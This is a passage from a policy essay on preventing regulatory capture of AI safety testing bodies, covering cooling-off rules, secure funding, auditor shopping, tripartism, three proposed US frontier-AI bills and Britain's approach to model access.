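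Waiting periods restrict the work officials can do after they leave government, as Britain's two-year limits on Rishi Sunak's work for Anthropic do. They don't cover people who take a company role while still in government, as Matt Clifford tried to do by combining a public post with a lobbying role at Anthropic.

An academic told Wei and colleagues that American conflict-of-interest reviews were less rigorous for AI than for older industries, because ethics officials often didn't know what different jobs at AI companies involved. Wei and colleagues suggest giving ethics offices more money and training in how the AI industry works.

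The usual objection to strict waiting periods before officials can join AI companies is that they would deter the few specialists who know how to test frontier models. Setting shorter periods for testers than for ministers might help, because a tester's knowledge of last year's models soon goes out of date, while a former minister's contacts may stay useful for years.

### What the Lords recommended in 2024

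A parliamentary committee proposed several of these safeguards early on. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that the risk of regulatory capture was growing as officials relied more on outside expertise. The peers wanted government to keep its links with industry but to guard against capture and groupthink by:

- measuring how new policies and standards would affect competition;
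- building outside criticism and systematic challenge into policymaking;
- training officials to understand the technology better;
- publishing proposed technical standards for consultation.

The peers also wanted more openness about people who took prominent government jobs in AI. Ministers would explain in general terms how they were dealing with each person's conflicts of interest, then confirm publicly within six months that they had finished. The proposal would have covered people entering government, but not people leaving it for a developer.

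The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government Response* (2024) defended what it called a "pro-innovation" approach. According to Computer Weekly, the government responded to concerns about capture by saying that AISI's researchers had to declare their conflicts of interest. Baroness Stowell, who then chaired the committee, replied in May that ministers were still doing too little to prevent capture in important public bodies.

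A declaration of interests can reveal that an official owns shares in a developer, but the committee was also worried about groupthink, which can affect officials who own no shares.

### Secure funding

A testing body needs funding that companies can't withdraw over findings they dislike, and that politicians can't cut because they object to its independence. Hatheway suggests funding independent research institutes with a mix of public and philanthropic money, some of it redirected from existing technology subsidies. Wei and colleagues recommend fully funding NIST, the agency that houses the American testing centre.

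A compulsory levy on developers is another option. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates much of British finance, gets its money from compulsory fees on the firms it regulates. A 0.1% levy on a developer with revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, twice the annual budget of the American centre. The company couldn't withhold the money after a harsh report, but a regulator that depends on such a levy has an interest in the industry's growth.

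Protection from yearly politics is harder to guarantee. Congress designed the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to draw its money from the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't depend on annual budgets. In 2025 the Trump administration's acting head of the bureau declined to request its next payment, and Congress then cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Secure funding can slow a hostile government but can't stop one that controls both the agency and the legislature.

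### Pay and computing power

Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70% of people with new AI doctorates go straight into the private sector. A government that can't compete for computing power or researchers has to rely on what companies say about their own models.

Wei and colleagues suggest better salaries, working conditions and training for regulators. AISI comes closest to testing this approach. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes it as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, and it has recruited people who could have earned far more at a developer.

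The obvious objection is cost, since governments can't match the companies' top salaries. Even with enough money, a government couldn't run a closed model in its own data centre unless the developer handed over the weights.

### Independent auditors and the risk of shopping around

Private auditors could supply expertise that governments lack, and several laws and proposals already include them. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary of American safety rules. The SI Force, a White House body, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

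Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, an annual audit would check whether a large developer was following its own published safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass. Only the very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the plan was good enough, as Amuse on X explains.

Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has promoted this model, wants licensed auditors to compete and the government to revoke the licences of those whose work proves unreliable. Competition should improve testing methods and prevent a shortage of auditors, but it also gives a developer more chances to find a lenient one.

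Suppose five licensed auditors each have a 20% chance of approving an inadequate safety plan, and their judgements are independent. If a regulator picks one auditor, the plan has a 20% chance of approval. If the company can keep asking auditors until one approves, the chance rises to about 67%. An auditor that wants repeat business also has a reason to be lenient.

A regulator could prevent this by assigning the auditor. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a version of this idea on factory pollution in Gujarat, India. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

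AI auditing may not work as well. An auditor can recheck a chimney's emissions with a standard instrument, but specialists still disagree about how to measure whether a model is dangerous. There are also few qualified auditors, so a regulator would struggle to find one with no ties to the company.

### A formal role for public-interest groups

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed adding a third party to regulation in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They called the idea tripartism. Regulators and companies often get better results by cooperating, but long cooperation can turn into capture. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore give a public-interest group three rights:

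- to see the information the regulator sees;
- to attend negotiations between the regulator and the company;
- to take the company to court under the same law as the regulator.

A company that wanted a quiet favour would then have to win over the group as well as the regulator. Other groups could compete for the role, so a group that became too friendly with the industry might lose it. This would make both an explicit exchange and an implicit bargain harder to hide.

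Workplace safety offers a partial precedent. Recognised trade unions in Britain can appoint safety representatives, who inspect workplaces and see relevant documents from the employer. A comparable arrangement in AI might let a consumer group with security clearance read AISI's unpublished findings and attend its meetings with developers. AISI voluntarily did a much narrower version of this when it gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, the transcripts from its July incident.

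Wei and colleagues consider advisory boards and public advocates, though they don't use the term "tripartism". One of their interviewees thought outsiders mattered most before officials had drafted a proposal, because the early framing shapes the eventual law. Wei and colleagues also warn that wider participation can slow policy down, which is a serious drawback when models improve within months. Someone would also have to choose which groups take part, and many have their own donors, former developer employees or strong views about AI.

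### Three American bills

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
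|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Power to block release | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Companies need approval before every release of an advanced model | The commerce secretary can block a model, and models must meet government standards |
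| Main threat to independence | Assessors may want to please the companies that hire them | Approval may become a prize worth lobbying for | Evaluators may become close to the staff they work beside |

The SAFE AI Act would do most to reduce dependence on the industry, because public employees would test models before a company used them internally or released them. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. If models' hacking abilities kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, they would grow about fourteenfold in those 18 months.

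Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest power to stop a release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A licence set out in law could still be an improvement, because companies and the public would have rules to point to. Schiff had called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

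Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version would have let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work only if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Fathom, which supported the bill, wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems earlier. The July version would also have barred states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. The revision would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

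The bills share a weakness in that they place all three regulators in the Commerce Department. Commerce promotes American business, its existing testing centre has a duty to defend American technology against foreign regulation, and the president chooses its secretary. An older American approach was to set up independent commissions, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes as combining expertise with political insulation. However, insulation from politicians doesn't protect a regulator from industry influence. The paper's first example is the Interstate Commerce Commission of 1887, which regulated the railways and which Richard Olney expected to side with them.

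None of the proposals is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", could also veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

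### Britain's position on legislation

The British government has moved away from its early plan to make AI companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. Ministers were promising a bill to do this in November 2024, when peers debated the Lords committee's report (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024). Two years later there was still no such law, and Kanishka Narayan had offered only to consider compulsory testing.

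The government has put more effort into diplomacy. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that Britain wanted to be an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards for frontier AI, and he plans to make this the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reported that in October Narayan announced stronger government cyber defences and new procedures for incidents involving AI agents.

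AISI still depends on negotiation for access to new models. That keeps relations friendly, but it preserves the conditions for an implicit bargain.

### What stronger powers could cost

Legally requiring companies to share information might leave AISI with less than it receives now. A law would probably list fewer items than Anthropic has shared voluntarily, and a company that resented the law could hand over only those. Its engineers might also stop answering informal questions if their answers could lead to a penalty. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by setting a legal minimum while keeping voluntary research partnerships, but the companies would decide how much extra help to give.

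Companies have more reason to capture a regulator that has more power. A company that captured AISI today might get a flattering report, while one that captured a licensing body might get its models approved quickly as a competitor's waited for months. Clear deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier to detect, but they would also help a well-funded developer challenge a regulator that was right to be cautious.

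Companies can also influence a safeguard before it becomes law. OpenAI's lobbyists supported some of the FRONTIER Act's provisions, according to a Washington Examiner report cited by Amuse on X. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might even make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it is now. Amodei's proposals the following month were tougher, so the leaked draft may not represent the company's final position. Legislators would still be wise to get independent advice on any text a developer offers them.

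### Would any of this have helped AISI in September 2026?

AISI missed one new model that month, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold others.

The simplest British testing law would bar a company from selling a model in Britain until AISI had examined it. Nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, so there would have been no British release to block. The law would have had more force over a model meant for general sale, such as Claude Opus 5.5, but even then it would probably have delayed the release to British customers until Washington allowed the test.

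Requiring developers to explain why they withhold a model would have been more useful. Anthropic gave AISI no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, according to NDTV Profit. If the law had required one, Parliament might have learned whether the company made the decision itself or followed an American request. Knowing this wouldn't have restored access, but ministers would have known whom to negotiate with.

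More money would have made little difference, since AISI was already the best-funded body of its kind. Cooling-off rules wouldn't have helped either. AISI could have tested a model like any other customer, but only after release and with the usual safeguards on. American auditors might have examined the models, but AISI would have needed permission to see their results.

Greater separation from ministers might even have slowed the return of access, since it came after ministers had negotiated with Washington and the developers. An independent regulator would have needed ministers to negotiate for it.

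If the reports about the White House are right, the most relevant safeguard would be an agreement between the two governments. According to Transformer, they promised in 2025 to advance the partnership between their testing bodies, but that didn't prevent the reported request a year later. A firmer agreement could give AISI new models at the same time as American testers, or at least guarantee it access to the Americans' test results. Washington could still break the agreement, and Trump has said he would resist attempts to rein in advanced AI.

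Narayan has also argued that Britain should develop more AI itself. The US government would find it harder to withhold a British model from AISI, but British ministers would then have a reason to protect the company that built it.
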